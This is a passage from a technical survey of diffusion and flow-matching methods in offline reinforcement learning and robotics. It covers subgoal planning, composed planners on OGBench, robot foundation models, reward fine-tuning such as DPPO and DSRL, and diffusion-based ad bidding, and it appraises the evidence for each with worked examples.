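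Suppose the flow model turns negative noise into −1 and positive noise into +1, and Q rises with a slope of 0.5 near both actions. With α = 10, the one-step policy shifts each action by 0.5 / (2 × 10) = 0.025 and keeps both routes. Moving an action from −1 to +1 would add a penalty of 10 × 2² = 40, so the policy does this only if α is small or the critic rates +1 much higher. The gradient would also have to carry the action through the values in between, where the critic has no data. DTQL, the earlier one-step method, does not pair noise with actions in this way, so its critic can determine which route the policy takes.

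In the OGBench comparison published with DIPOLE, flow Q-learning succeeded 29 per cent of the time on the two-cube tasks, about twice as often as IDQL. DIPOLE did much better but still failed more often than it succeeded.

A diffusion policy can also use guidance to aim at a goal without a critic. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested CFGRL, a policy that generates actions with classifier-free guidance. When moving a simple point through the large maze, it reached the goal 74.6 per cent of the time. With a four-legged robot, it succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time in the large maze, slightly less than the 23.0 per cent for ordinary goal-conditioned cloning, and never in the giant maze. A more expressive distribution of actions evidently does little to help a robot reach a goal hundreds of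 steps away.

### Choosing a subgoal first

One reason for these failures is that errors in a critic's estimates can outweigh the difference in value between neighbouring states when the goal is distant. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple case in which an agent on a line can step left or right. Suppose the goal is 100 steps to the right, and each value estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the distance to the goal. The true values of the two possible next states differ by only 2, while the errors have a standard deviation of about 10, so the agent steps the wrong way 44 per cent of the time.

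*Hierarchical implicit Q-learning* (HIQL), which does not use diffusion, reduces this error by making two decisions. A high-level policy picks a *subgoal* on the way to the goal, and a low-level policy picks actions that lead to the subgoal. If the high-level policy chooses between points ten steps to the left and ten to the right, each decision is wrong about 8 per cent of the time, so the agent steps the wrong way about 15 per cent of the time.

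Zhang and colleagues' Diffusion Subgoal Planning (DSP) replaces HIQL's high-level policy with a generative model and keeps the low-level policy. Despite its name, DSP uses flow matching. In the AntMaze tasks, the model learns to generate the state 25 time steps ahead. When the agent acts, classifier-free guidance of strength ω steers this subgoal towards the goal g.

No separate value function chooses the subgoal, but the guidance has a similar effect. By Bayes' rule, subgoals that often precede g in the recorded trajectories become more likely once the model receives g as input. The corresponding target is

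p(w | s) · P(g | s, w)^ω,

up to rescaling, where w is the subgoal, s is the current state and P(g | s, w) describes how likely a recorded trajectory is to continue to g after passing through w. Suppose that 80 per cent of trajectories go left and 20 per cent go right, and that 10 per cent of the former and 60 per cent of the latter continue to the goal. With ω = 1, the model goes right 60 per cent of the time. With ω = 3, the usual value for AntMaze, it does so 98 per cent of the time. As with other guided samplers, the result for noisy samples is only approximate.

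The table gives success rates from the same set of experiments. OTA is another hierarchical method without diffusion, which improves HIQL's high-level value function.

| OGBench task | Goal-conditioned cloning | HIQL | OTA | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, giant | 2.2 | 5.0 | 69.4 | 43.4 |
| AntMaze, large | 23.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 |
| AntMaze, giant | 0.0 | 58.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| HumanoidMaze, giant | 0.0 | 5.0 | 81.4 | 66.0 |
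| Two cubes | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 30.8 |
| Everyday objects (Scene) | 4.8 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 62.6 |

DSP has the highest total across all the tasks, but OTA matches it in the giant AntMaze and does better in two other giant mazes. A hierarchy therefore matters more than a generative model for reaching distant goals. DSP's advantage is clearer in tasks where a robot arm handles objects.

An ablation separates the contributions of the generative model and the guidance. In the giant AntMaze, a simpler model that imitates the state 25 steps ahead succeeded 14.8 per cent of the time. The flow model succeeded 43.8 per cent of the time without guidance, and full DSP 69.2 per cent. In the large maze, the simpler model and the unguided flow model had almost the same success rate (58.0 and 58.2 per cent), so almost all the improvement there came from guidance.

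Too much guidance lowers the success rate. In the giant AntMaze, raising ω from 3 to 10 cut it from 69.2 to 27.0 per cent. Subgoals moved further from the data, and the share that was both valid and within the robot's reach fell from 62.1 to 40.6 per cent.

DSP can also learn subgoals that were reached only by luck. If the recorded robot entered a teleporter and happened to come out near the goal, the training data present that exit as a subgoal the agent could choose. On the teleport maze with "explore" data, DSP scored 21.4 and HIQL 26.8, although DSP outscored HIQL on the medium and large mazes with the same kind of data. With the more purposeful "navigate" data, DSP scored 59.8 on the teleport maze and HIQL 43.4. The weakness therefore depends on the data as well as the randomness, and the "explore" results vary widely between runs.

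### High D4RL scores, near-zero OGBench scores

HDMI and HD are older hierarchical diffusion planners. Each uses one diffusion model to generate distant subgoals and another to fill in the path between them. On D4RL's AntMaze with diverse data, HD scored 88.7 in the medium maze. In the large maze, HDMI scored 71.5, HD 83.6 and DSP 95.4.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the three planners on OGBench, using the same data, number of training updates and test goals. The older planners originally described goals differently, so the comparison includes two versions of AntMaze. In one, goals and subgoals are full states, including the robot's joint angles and velocities, and in the other they are only positions in the maze.

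| Task | Goals and subgoals | HDMI | HD | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, large | Positions | 61.2 | 73.6 | 93.6 |
| PointMaze, giant | Positions | 26.4 | 12.6 | 43.4 |
| AntMaze, large | Full states | 53.4 | 64.0 | 92.0 |
| AntMaze, large | Positions | 65.0 | 74.4 | 96.0 |
| AntMaze, giant | Full states | 0.0 | 0.2 | 69.2 |
| AntMaze, giant | Positions | 22.8 | 8.6 | 77.2 |

OGBench's large maze has the same layout as D4RL's, and HD scores only moderately lower there than on D4RL. HD fails almost completely in the giant maze, where the route is much longer. Using positions instead of full states helps both older planners, but HD still fails in more than nine out of ten episodes. A D4RL score above 80 was therefore a poor predictor of performance in a larger maze.

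The comparison is weakened because the team that developed DSP also reimplemented and tuned the other planners. They kept each planner's architecture and adjusted its main settings, but its original developers might have got better results. Such differences can be large, as the two Diffusion-QL averages show, and could plausibly change the ranking of HDMI and HD or narrow DSP's lead in the large maze. The 69-point gap in the giant maze is harder to explain this way, though an independent replication would settle the question.

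### Composing overlapping segments

DSP does much worse when it has to stitch trajectories together. On the "stitch" data, its success rate falls from 92.0 to 51.8 per cent in the large AntMaze, where HIQL reaches 63.6, and from 69.2 to 8.6 per cent in the giant one. This is probably because DSP learns which subgoals precede a goal from pairs within the same trajectory. If no trajectory runs from the start to the goal, nothing in the data directly links the two. A value function can link them by passing value backwards from one trajectory to another where they meet.

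CompDiffuser, which Luo, Mishra and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the link by *composing* plans. It trains a diffusion model only on short segments, but generates several of them at once so that the end of each overlaps the beginning of the next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, write the distribution of a plan with K segments as

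p(τ) ∝ p(τ₁ | s₀, τ₂) · p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) · … · p(τ_K | τ_{K−1}, g).

The first segment has to fit the current state s₀, the last has to fit the goal g, and every segment has to fit its neighbours. At each denoising step, the model updates every segment using the current noisy versions of its neighbours. Finally, the sampler merges the overlaps, and an inverse dynamics model computes the actions. In the giant AntMaze, nine segments of 160 states with overlaps of 56 form a plan of 9 × 160 − 8 × 56 = 992 states, although the model was never trained on a trajectory of that length.

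Neighbouring segments can still follow incompatible routes. For example, an upper and a lower corridor may both lead through the area where two segments overlap. Each segment starts from its own random noise, and early in denoising its neighbour is too noisy to provide much information, so one segment may end up in the upper corridor and the other in the lower. Each path is reasonable by itself, but the merged plan passes through the wall between the corridors. If every overlap had two equally likely corridors and the segments' routes were independent, all eight pairs of neighbours would match in one plan out of 256.

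### Coupling the noise

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026 changes only the starting noise. The lead author is the same as for DSP. For a segment k in the middle of the plan, the noise is

εₖ = √ρ_g · ε_all + √(ρ_l/2) · (ε_left + ε_right) + √(1 − ρ_g − ρ_l) · ε_own.

The starting noise for segment k is a weighted sum of four independent standard Gaussians. All segments share ε_all, segment k shares ε_left with the segment before it and ε_right with the one after, and only segment k uses ε_own. Neighbouring segments therefore start from similar noise. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1, each segment's noise is still standard Gaussian, as in training, so the model doesn't need retraining.

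In the maze experiments, ρ_g = 0.15 and ρ_l = 0.8, so the correlation between two neighbours in the middle of the plan is 0.15 + 0.8/2 = 0.55. If the sign of one combination of noise values decides which corridor a segment takes, two neighbours with correlation c agree with probability

1/2 + arcsin(c)/π.

Neighbouring segments then agree 69 per cent of the time instead of 50, or 75 per cent if one of them is the first or last segment, which has only one neighbour. Over nine segments, the expected number of disagreements falls from 4 to about 2.4. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the same feature of the noise decides the corridor in both segments. The shared noise actually matches positions counted from the start of each segment, while the end of one segment overlaps the start of the next.

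The next table gives success rates on the "stitch" data. CDGS is a version of CompDiffuser that searches among many candidate plans. All three composed planners use the same trained model, and Zhang and colleagues again ran every baseline themselves.

| Task | Decision Diffuser | CompDiffuser | CDGS | CompDiffuser with coupled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, giant | 0.0 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 77.6 |
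| AntMaze, large | 0.2 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 96.0 |
| AntMaze, giant | 0.0 | 65.2 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| HumanoidMaze, giant | 20.4 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| AntSoccer, open arena | 20.4 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 82.8 |
| AntSoccer, medium maze | 1.0 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 15.0 |

Composition makes the largest difference. In the giant AntMaze, plain CompDiffuser succeeds in almost two thirds of episodes, while HIQL and Decision Diffuser, which generates a single long plan, never succeed. This is the clearest case on OGBench of trajectory generation succeeding where the tested value-based methods fail. Coupling the noise adds another 11 points without slowing planning, which took 10.9 seconds, compared with 11.6 for plain CompDiffuser and 73.7 for CDGS. Coupled noise also improved CDGS, from 78.4 to 82.8.

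Zhang and colleagues also checked the first plan of each episode for wall crossings. In the giant AntMaze, coupling raised the share of valid plans from 28.0 to 85.2 per cent. Surprisingly, few of the failures without coupling came from merging valid segments. Only 10.0 per cent of CompDiffuser's plans had nine valid segments and an invalid merged path. In 63.6 per cent, at least one segment crossed a wall by itself, and coupling cut this to 14.2 per cent. Perhaps a segment has to cross a wall to connect neighbours that run through different corridors. In the giant PointMaze, merging caused a larger share of the failures.

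Because the agent replans when it strays too far from its path, it can fail with a valid plan or succeed with an invalid one. Without replanning, success in the giant AntMaze drops to 28.4 per cent for CompDiffuser and 42.8 per cent with coupled noise. With coupled noise, about half of the valid plans therefore seem to fail during execution. Generating 40 plans and rejecting those that cross a wall is a simpler remedy that recovers much of the gain. It raised CompDiffuser's score from 65.2 to 73.6, but it requires a map of the maze. Using both remedies raised the score to 84.8.

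### The role without a harder test

Researchers have hardly tested state denoisers for offline reinforcement learning outside D4RL. DMBP's main results come from D4RL's three locomotion robots, and FORL's come from its mazes and kitchen. The work on purifying Atari screens uses a different benchmark, but it protects agents that learned online. OGBench's standard tasks give the agent accurate states or clean images, so researchers would have to add sensor faults to test denoisers on them.

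Its longer tasks would show whether a denoiser's errors stay small over 3,000 time steps. The teleport mazes would test how a denoiser handles several distinct possible positions. If the position sensor failed just as the robot entered a teleporter, the robot could be at any of three exits, and DMBP's averaged estimate might lie inside a wall.

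## Physical robots and deployed systems

Diffusion policies control many physical robots, and diffusion planners set advertising bids on large commercial platforms. But no one appears to have tested a state denoiser that cleans a physical robot's sensor readings for a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning.

Physical results are also harder to interpret than simulated ones. Whether a robot folds a shirt depends on the demonstrations, cameras, network and low-level controller, as well as on how the policy generates actions. Researchers can attribute a success to diffusion only if they keep the other factors the same, and few physical experiments do this.

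### Blind trials of imitation

Chi and colleagues ran 20 trials for most of Diffusion Policy's physical tasks, which is enough to detect only large differences between policies. If two policies each succeed half the time, luck alone can produce a 30-point gap between their measured success rates after 20 trials each, and a gap of nearly 20 points after 50 trials each.

Toyota Research Institute designed the experiments in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) to detect smaller effects. Its researchers trained a *large behaviour model*, a single diffusion policy for many tasks, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They recorded about 545 of those hours themselves, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from public datasets. The policy receives camera images, the positions of two robot arms and a written instruction. It generates a chunk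 of 16 actions, and the robot executes eight of them over 0.8 seconds before replanning.

The researchers then fine-tuned this model on one task at a time and compared it with a policy trained from scratch on the same task. The physical trials worked as follows:

1. An operator recreates a starting scene by matching the live camera image to a stored one.
2. The robot runs every policy from that scene in random order, and the operator does not know which policy is running.
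3. The operator answers yes-or-no questions about the run, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
4. The operator moves on to a new scene, until each policy has 50 trials per task and condition.

There were 1,800 physical trials. Other staff checked about 27 per cent of the runs and disagreed with the original judgement of whether the robot had succeeded in 2.3 per cent of cases. The researchers deliberately made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50 per cent, so the differences between policies are more informative than the rates themselves.

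| Tasks | Conditions | Comparisons in which the fine-tuned model did significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Short physical tasks, included in pretraining | Usual | 2 of 3 |
| Short physical tasks, included in pretraining | Different robot station or objects | 2 of 5 |
| Long physical tasks, new to the model | Usual | 2 of 5 by success, 4 of 5 by share of steps completed |
| Simulated tasks, included in pretraining | Usual | 3 of 16 |
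| Simulated tasks, included in pretraining | Different lighting, textures and camera positions | 10 of 16 |

When the researchers pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned model was significantly better than the single-task policies in every setting. The researchers also estimate that pretraining cuts the demonstrations needed for a new task by a factor of three to five. A policy trained from scratch on all the demonstrations of setting a breakfast table never completed the task, while a large behaviour model fine-tuned on 15 per cent of them did significantly better. Without fine-tuning, the large model was no better than the single-task policies on average, and it was worse on some physical tasks.

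The tests under changed conditions matter most for deployment. Some trials used a new station with slightly different cameras and surroundings, and others used unfamiliar objects and added clutter. Both kinds of policy succeeded less often on most tasks. In simulation, pretraining helped more when conditions changed, so its benefit may be easy to miss in a test that closely matches the training data.

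Even under the usual conditions, with no unfamiliar scenes, the fine-tuned model left the robot at its starting position in 89 of 200 runs of one simulated task. Some recordings begin with the robot standing idle, and policies trained on them often had trouble starting to move. The researchers had removed these idle periods from the simulated fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data, which may explain the failure.

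This study is strong evidence for pretraining a diffusion policy on varied data. It does not test whether diffusion is better than other ways of generating actions, because both sides of the comparison use the same diffusion network. The statistics cover variation between trials but not between training runs. After the trials, the Toyota researchers discovered that a coding error had affected how they scaled some of the pretraining data. They warn that such scaling decisions often affect performance more than architecture or algorithm does, and that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

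More data has not removed the problem of unfamiliar conditions. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a later paper by Lin, Arora and colleagues from the same institute, still reports that the coverage of available robot data limits how well large behaviour models generalise.

### Robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a large network that developers train on many robots and tasks and then adapt to a particular use. The π models from the company Physical Intelligence are among the best known. They combine a vision-language model, which interprets images and written instructions, with a smaller network called an action expert, which generates the movements. Physical Intelligence chose flow matching for the action expert of π0, its first model, because dexterous tasks require up to 50 motor commands per second.

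*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the later π0.6 model, which has a vision-language model with four billion parameters and an action expert with 860 million. The action expert generates chunks of joint positions by flow matching. During training, the vision-language model also learns to predict the same actions as a sequence of discrete symbols, much as a language model predicts words. The flow-matching loss trains only the action expert, which turns the vision-language model's internal representation into smooth commands, so the vision-language model learns about actions from the discrete symbols. It is therefore hard to tell how much flow matching contributes when such a robot succeeds.

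The company has also released a version of π0 that generates actions only as discrete symbols, so flow matching is not the only method that works. Pan and colleagues similarly found that regression often performed as well as flow matching when both used the same network and action chunks.

The π0.7 model followed in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) evaluates it on several kinds of robot, in tasks that require speed, dexterity, following instructions and recombining learned skills. In an announcement quoted in ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with 'Untrained' Skills*, Physical Intelligence says the model folded shirts with a robot for which it had no shirt-folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company attributes such abilities to the training recipe rather than the architecture, which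 again pairs a four-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter action expert.

Reports from workplaces are less controlled. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports company figures for two robots using π0.6, one that worked in a laundry without human help 92 per cent of the time and one that packed 165 items per hour in a warehouse. These figures describe whole systems. Measuring what flow contributed would require running the same robot in the same laundry with a different action expert.

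In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers, who can upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model and run it on the company's servers. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) shows a wheel loader in Utah filling a dump truck in a commercial deployment with nobody in the cab, and a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of machine parts after its developers had worked with the system for four days. The company chose these examples, so they are better evidence of the range of uses than of reliability. Later that month, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported on the company's commercial position.

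### Delay

Running a large model on a remote server adds transmission time to the time denoising takes. A π0 chunk contains 50 actions, which last one second at 50 commands per second. If a new chunk takes 0.2 seconds to compute and transmit, the robot needs ten commands to cover the gap. It can stop and wait, which makes its movement jerky, or carry on with the old chunk. If it carries on, the new chunk is based on an observation 0.2 seconds old and may take a different route around an obstacle from the one the robot has begun.

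In June 2025, Physical Intelligence published real-time action chunking, a method for this problem that it says preserves speed and precision when delays are long. Delay still matters in practice. Most of the deployments the company described in October 2026 used remote servers, and some had network problems.

Using fewer sampling steps would shorten computation time but not transmission time. The few-step flow policies of Dong and colleagues matched or outperformed slower diffusion methods, but the tests were simulated. On a physical robot, a smaller network or an onboard computer might save more time than removing a few steps.

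### Fine-tuning with reward: DPPO

A cloned robot policy can improve through practice, usually with a policy-gradient method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The robot tries an action, and the method raises that action's probability if the result was better than expected or lowers it if the result was worse. This requires a formula for the action's probability. A diffusion policy has no simple one, because many denoising paths can end at the same action.

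Ren, Lidard and colleagues avoid this problem in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024), or DPPO, by treating every denoising step as a decision. The sampler draws each less noisy action from a Gaussian with a known mean and standard deviation, so each step has a simple probability even though the complete chain does not. In simplified form, the gradient is

∇J = E Σₜ Σₖ Aₜ · ∇ log p(aₜᵏ⁻¹ | aₜᵏ, sₜ).

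The advantage Aₜ measures how much more reward the robot collected from time step t onward than the critic predicted. Only the final, clean action reaches the robot and earns a reward, but Aₜ is used to train all the denoising steps that produced it.

Suppose one step has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.38. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.1² = 8. The update moves the mean towards 0.38 if the advantage is positive and away from it if the advantage is negative. PPO also limits how far a single update can change the policy.

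DPPO usually fine-tunes only the last steps of the denoising chain, such as the last 10 of 20, which saves memory and time. It also keeps the noise in each step above a minimum, because a policy that always takes the same action in a given state can't find a better one.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on a furniture task in which a robot arm attaches a table leg. They pretrained the policy on 50 simulated demonstrations, fine-tuned it in simulation and then ran it on a physical arm without any physical training data. It succeeded in 16 of 20 physical trials. A Gaussian policy also fine-tuned with PPO reached 88 per cent success in simulation but failed in every physical trial, apparently because its movements were jittery. With an added cloning loss to keep it near the demonstrations, the Gaussian policy reached 53 per cent in simulation and 50 per cent on the physical arm.

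This is one of the few physical experiments that change the type of policy while keeping the task, the demonstrations and the kind of reinforcement learning the same. It supports diffusion, with some reservations. The difference between 16 and 10 successes in 20 trials could be luck (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.1). The difference between 16 and 0 is too large to be luck, but it might be due more to jitter than to the shape of the action distribution, and a penalty on abrupt movements might have helped the Gaussian policy.

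Ren and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage. Every denoising step adds some noise and then pulls the action back towards the demonstrations, so the robot explores sensible variations of what it already does. The repeated steps also make training more stable. In a simulated obstacle course, they gradually added noise to the executed actions during fine-tuning. The Gaussian policy collapsed, but a diffusion policy with at least four denoising steps did not.

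Researchers have since applied DPPO to humanoid robots. In *REFINE-DP*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion policy to choose a walking velocity and hand positions, which a separate controller converts into joint movements. They started with 50 demonstrations by human operators, expanded them to 1,000 with scripted planners, and then fine-tuned the diffusion policy and the controller together in simulation. The success rate exceeded 90 per cent in simulation, even in situations outside the pretraining data. They also ran the system on a physical humanoid, which opened doors and carried boxes. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) fine-tunes a humanoid's diffusion policy in the same way, and varies the simulated physics during training so that the policy can transfer directly to the robot.

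These methods need no practice on a physical robot, but they need a simulator that is accurate enough for the task, which is easier to build for rigid objects such as table legs than for deformable ones such as wet towels.

### Steering through the starting noise: DSRL

A robot can also practise in the real world if it needs few enough trials. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues make this possible in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), or DSRL, by leaving the diffusion policy unchanged. They use a sampler that adds no fresh noise after the start, so the starting noise w completely determines the action:

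a = F(s, w).

The noise vector w is normally random, but in DSRL a second, small policy chooses it. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains that policy, treating w as its action. For example, if positive noise leads to the right-hand route and negative noise to the left, and only the right-hand route succeeds, the small policy learns to choose positive noise. The method doesn't need to backpropagate through the denoising chain or inspect the diffusion policy's weights, so a developer could use it on a proprietary model running on someone else's server, provided the server accepts a chosen noise vector.

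One version of DSRL can also learn from recorded data, which contain actions but not the noise behind them. It trains an ordinary critic Q(s, a) on the recorded actions, then trains a second critic on noise vectors w to match Q(s, F(s, w)). If two noise vectors lead to nearly the same action, trying one is enough to estimate the value of both.

On a physical robot arm, a diffusion policy trained on ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 trials. After about 40 episodes of practice with DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. RLPD, a reinforcement-learning method that started from the same demonstrations but had no pretrained policy, succeeded in none, even with human corrections. DSRL also improved π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters. Its success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 to 18 out of 20 after 80 episodes. At putting a spoon on a plate, it rose from 15 to 19 out of 20 after 65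 episodes, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison with RLPD shows how much a pretrained policy helps, but not that the policy had to be a diffusion model. The method does need some noise input that controls the action.

DSRL can only choose among actions that the frozen policy can generate, so it is unlikely to restore a route that the policy has lost. Most of the standard Push-T policies tested by Zhang, Chen and colleagues had lost a route. However, a policy that never completes a task may still be able to generate the right actions for each part of it. On an OGBench task with two cubes, the cloned flow policy never succeeded, but DSRL raised the success rate to 53 per cent using only the recorded data. In the giant AntMaze, both scored 0.

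### Conditioning on advantage: π\*0.6

The third approach retrains the whole model but avoids policy gradients. Amin and colleagues give π0.6 an extra text input that labels each recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage. The model learns from both good and bad actions, and when the robot acts, the input is always "positive".

The labels come from a value function V that estimates how many time steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, and a failed episode ends with a large penalty. The advantage over the next n steps is

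Aₜ = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

Suppose the value function predicts 60 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 44. The advantage is −10 − 44 + 60 = 6, so the robot has made faster progress than expected. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 60 = −30. An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a task-specific threshold. Actions human operators take to correct the robot always get a positive label.

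This resembles conditioning on a high return, which can favour a worse action that happened to turn out well. In the earlier example, the choice is between a safe reward of 0.6 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 or 0, with each action equally common in the data. The average value is 0.55, so the safe action has an advantage of 0.05, a winning gamble 0.45 and a losing one −0.55. With a threshold of zero, every safe action and half of the gambles get a positive label, and the conditioned policy chooses the safe action two thirds of the time. With a threshold of 0.1, only winning gambles get a positive label, and the policy always gambles. A yes-or-no label therefore reduces the problem only if the threshold is not too high.

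The tests covered folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. Practice more than doubled successes per hour on the espresso task and the hardest laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with fine-tuning the same model on demonstrations alone. The success rate exceeded 90 per cent on nearly every task except the hardest laundry task. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

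| Method | New experience | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| DPPO, table leg | Simulated practice only | 16 successes in 20 trials |
| DSRL, cube into bowl | About 40 episodes | 2 → 9 successes in 10 trials |
| DSRL with π0, toaster | 80 episodes | 5 → 18 successes in 20 trials |
| DSRL with π0, spoon | 65 episodes | 15 → 19 successes in 20 trials |
| Advantage conditioning, T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 episodes | 50% more successes per hour |
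| Advantage conditioning, boxes | Two rounds of 960 episodes, 360 of them with human corrections | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Advantage conditioning, T-shirt with collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 episodes | 97% success |

The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so the rows are not a ranking. Turning on a toaster takes much less time than assembling a box, which can take up to ten minutes. The robot assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice than before it, and improved only after the second.

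Amin and colleagues also trained the same flow model on the same data from physical robots with weighted regression and with a form of PPO. Both produced far fewer folded items per hour than advantage conditioning. The flow-matching part was the same in each case, so the comparison shows only the effect of how the model uses reward. PPO works best on fresh data from the current policy, which DPPO could easily generate in simulation. Here PPO had to reuse a fixed collection from several earlier policies, so the result does not contradict DPPO's success.

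The practice required people to judge whether each episode had succeeded, reset the scene and sometimes take over the controls. Their labour can cost more than the computing time, so the number of episodes understates the effort a new task requires.

### Planning for driving

A diffusion planner for driving generates the car's path over the next few seconds, and sometimes the paths of surrounding traffic. The nuPlan and NAVSIM benchmarks test such planners on scenes recorded on real roads. In nuPlan, the planner controls a simulated car among other vehicles that either repeat their recorded movements or follow simple rules. In NAVSIM, which Liang and colleagues used to test their fine-tuned driving model, the planner produces one short path per scene, and the other road users don't respond to it.

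Recorded scenes have realistic roads and traffic, but the other vehicles don't react to the simulated car. If it pulls out in front of one, a real driver might brake, while the recorded vehicle continues as before. The benchmark may therefore penalise a reasonable manoeuvre. It may also reward a planner that has learned to fit in with the recorded traffic but would confuse human drivers on the road. NuPlan supplies the positions of the other vehicles, so it doesn't test what happens when the car's sensors miss one.

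A convincing road test would compare a diffusion planner with another planner in the same car, with the same sensors and on the same routes, by counting how often a safety driver has to intervene. If one planner needed an intervention every 100 kilometres and the other every 200, each would have to drive about 4,500 kilometres to give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### Bidding for advertisements

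Online advertising has produced larger comparisons because experiments are cheap and mistakes are rarely dangerous. An advertiser sets a budget, and an automatic system adjusts its bids during the day to get as many sales as possible. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state includes the remaining time and money, and the action sets how high to bid. The system can't safely explore with real budgets, so it learns from past records.

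*AIGB* (2024) introduced DiffBid, which works like Decision Diffuser. DiffBid divides the day into 96 periods of 15 minutes and generates a sequence of future states, conditioned on a high return and any constraints, such as a limit on the cost per click. An inverse dynamics model then computes the bid.

From 1 to 8 February 2024, Alibaba compared DiffBid with IQL in an *A/B test*, a live experiment in which two systems run side by side. Each handled 2,068 advertising plans with the same total budget. DiffBid produced 2.81 per cent more sales by value than IQL and 3.36 per cent more sales per unit of spending, while spending 0.53 per cent less. It took 0.2 seconds per request, compared with 0.07 for IQL, but the difference hardly matters when the system plans in 15-minute periods.

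This is good evidence that a diffusion planner can run in a commercial system and do at least as well as a strong offline method. It is weaker evidence that diffusion caused the gain, because DiffBid also differs from IQL in planning ahead and in conditioning on return. The results table gives totals without confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much they would vary from week to week. Advertisers compete in the same auctions, so some of the extra sales may have been taken from other advertisers, and the gain could shrink if every advertiser used the new system.

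The simulated results in the same paper also need some caution. DiffBid beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 8 per cent, but the researchers ran each method 50 times and averaged only the five best scores. This favours methods whose results vary widely, and it doesn't show how well a method would perform for an advertiser on an average day.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tested a later diffusion bidder against the Decision Transformer it was already using. Both are generative models of sequences, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of diffusion. *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025) reports that, over seven days with about 14,700 campaigns per day, the diffusion bidder produced 2.0 per cent more conversions (sales or other actions the advertiser wants) for a similar cost. It took six milliseconds longer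 per request, well within the time available.

Newer systems add parts to the basic planner. *Expert-Guided Diffusion Planner for Auto-Bidding* (2025) guides the planner with generated examples of expert bidding and reports a significant improvement over DiffBid in a week-long live test. Both systems use diffusion, so the test measures the value of the additions. *AHBid* (2026) uses a diffusion planner to set goals for several advertising channels and a separate controller to adjust the bids as results come in. The planner ran in 0.04 seconds. In a two-week test in August 2025, AHBid outperformed HiBid, an earlier hierarchical system. The two systems have different planners and controllers, so the test doesn't separate the planner's effect from the controller's.

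### The missing trial of state denoising

There seem to be no comparable field results for state denoisers such as DMBP and FORL. One obstacle is that DMBP needs clean training data, which a simulator provides but a physical robot's sensors do not. A cloned policy may also have less need for a denoiser, because it learns from readings that already contain ordinary sensor noise.

Researchers could obtain clean states with a motion-capture system, which uses several external cameras to track markers on the robot's body. They could train the denoiser on these measurements and check its estimates against them. During the trials, the robot would receive only the readings from its own sensors.

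The faults should be realistic, such as a loose joint sensor, a camera with a dirty lens or a GPS receiver between tall buildings. These produce errors that last for some time and may depend on where the robot is. Adding independent Gaussian noise to a good sensor would mostly repeat the simulated tests. Some trials should also include a push or a slippery floor, to check that the denoiser does not filter out a real disturbance as sensor error.

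To isolate the effect of diffusion, the experiment would run one fixed policy with state estimates from several sources: the raw readings, a nonlinear Kalman filter with a learned dynamics model, an ordinary network that predicts the state from the same history, and the diffusion denoiser. The ordinary network is the most important comparison, because if it does as well as the denoiser, the benefit comes from using the history and not from diffusion.

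The main measure should be task success, and the second should be state estimation error, because the average error can be small even when a few large errors make the robot fall. Trials without faults would show whether denoising does harm when the sensors work. The experiment would need about 80 trials per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 60 to 80 per cent. The operators should not know which method is running.

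The test would also cover speed. At 50 commands per second, the robot has 20 milliseconds for each decision. DMBP's ten denoising steps have to run in order, which leaves less than two milliseconds per step after allowing for the policy's own computation. If the estimate arrives late, the robot acts on out-of-date information, even if the estimate was accurate.
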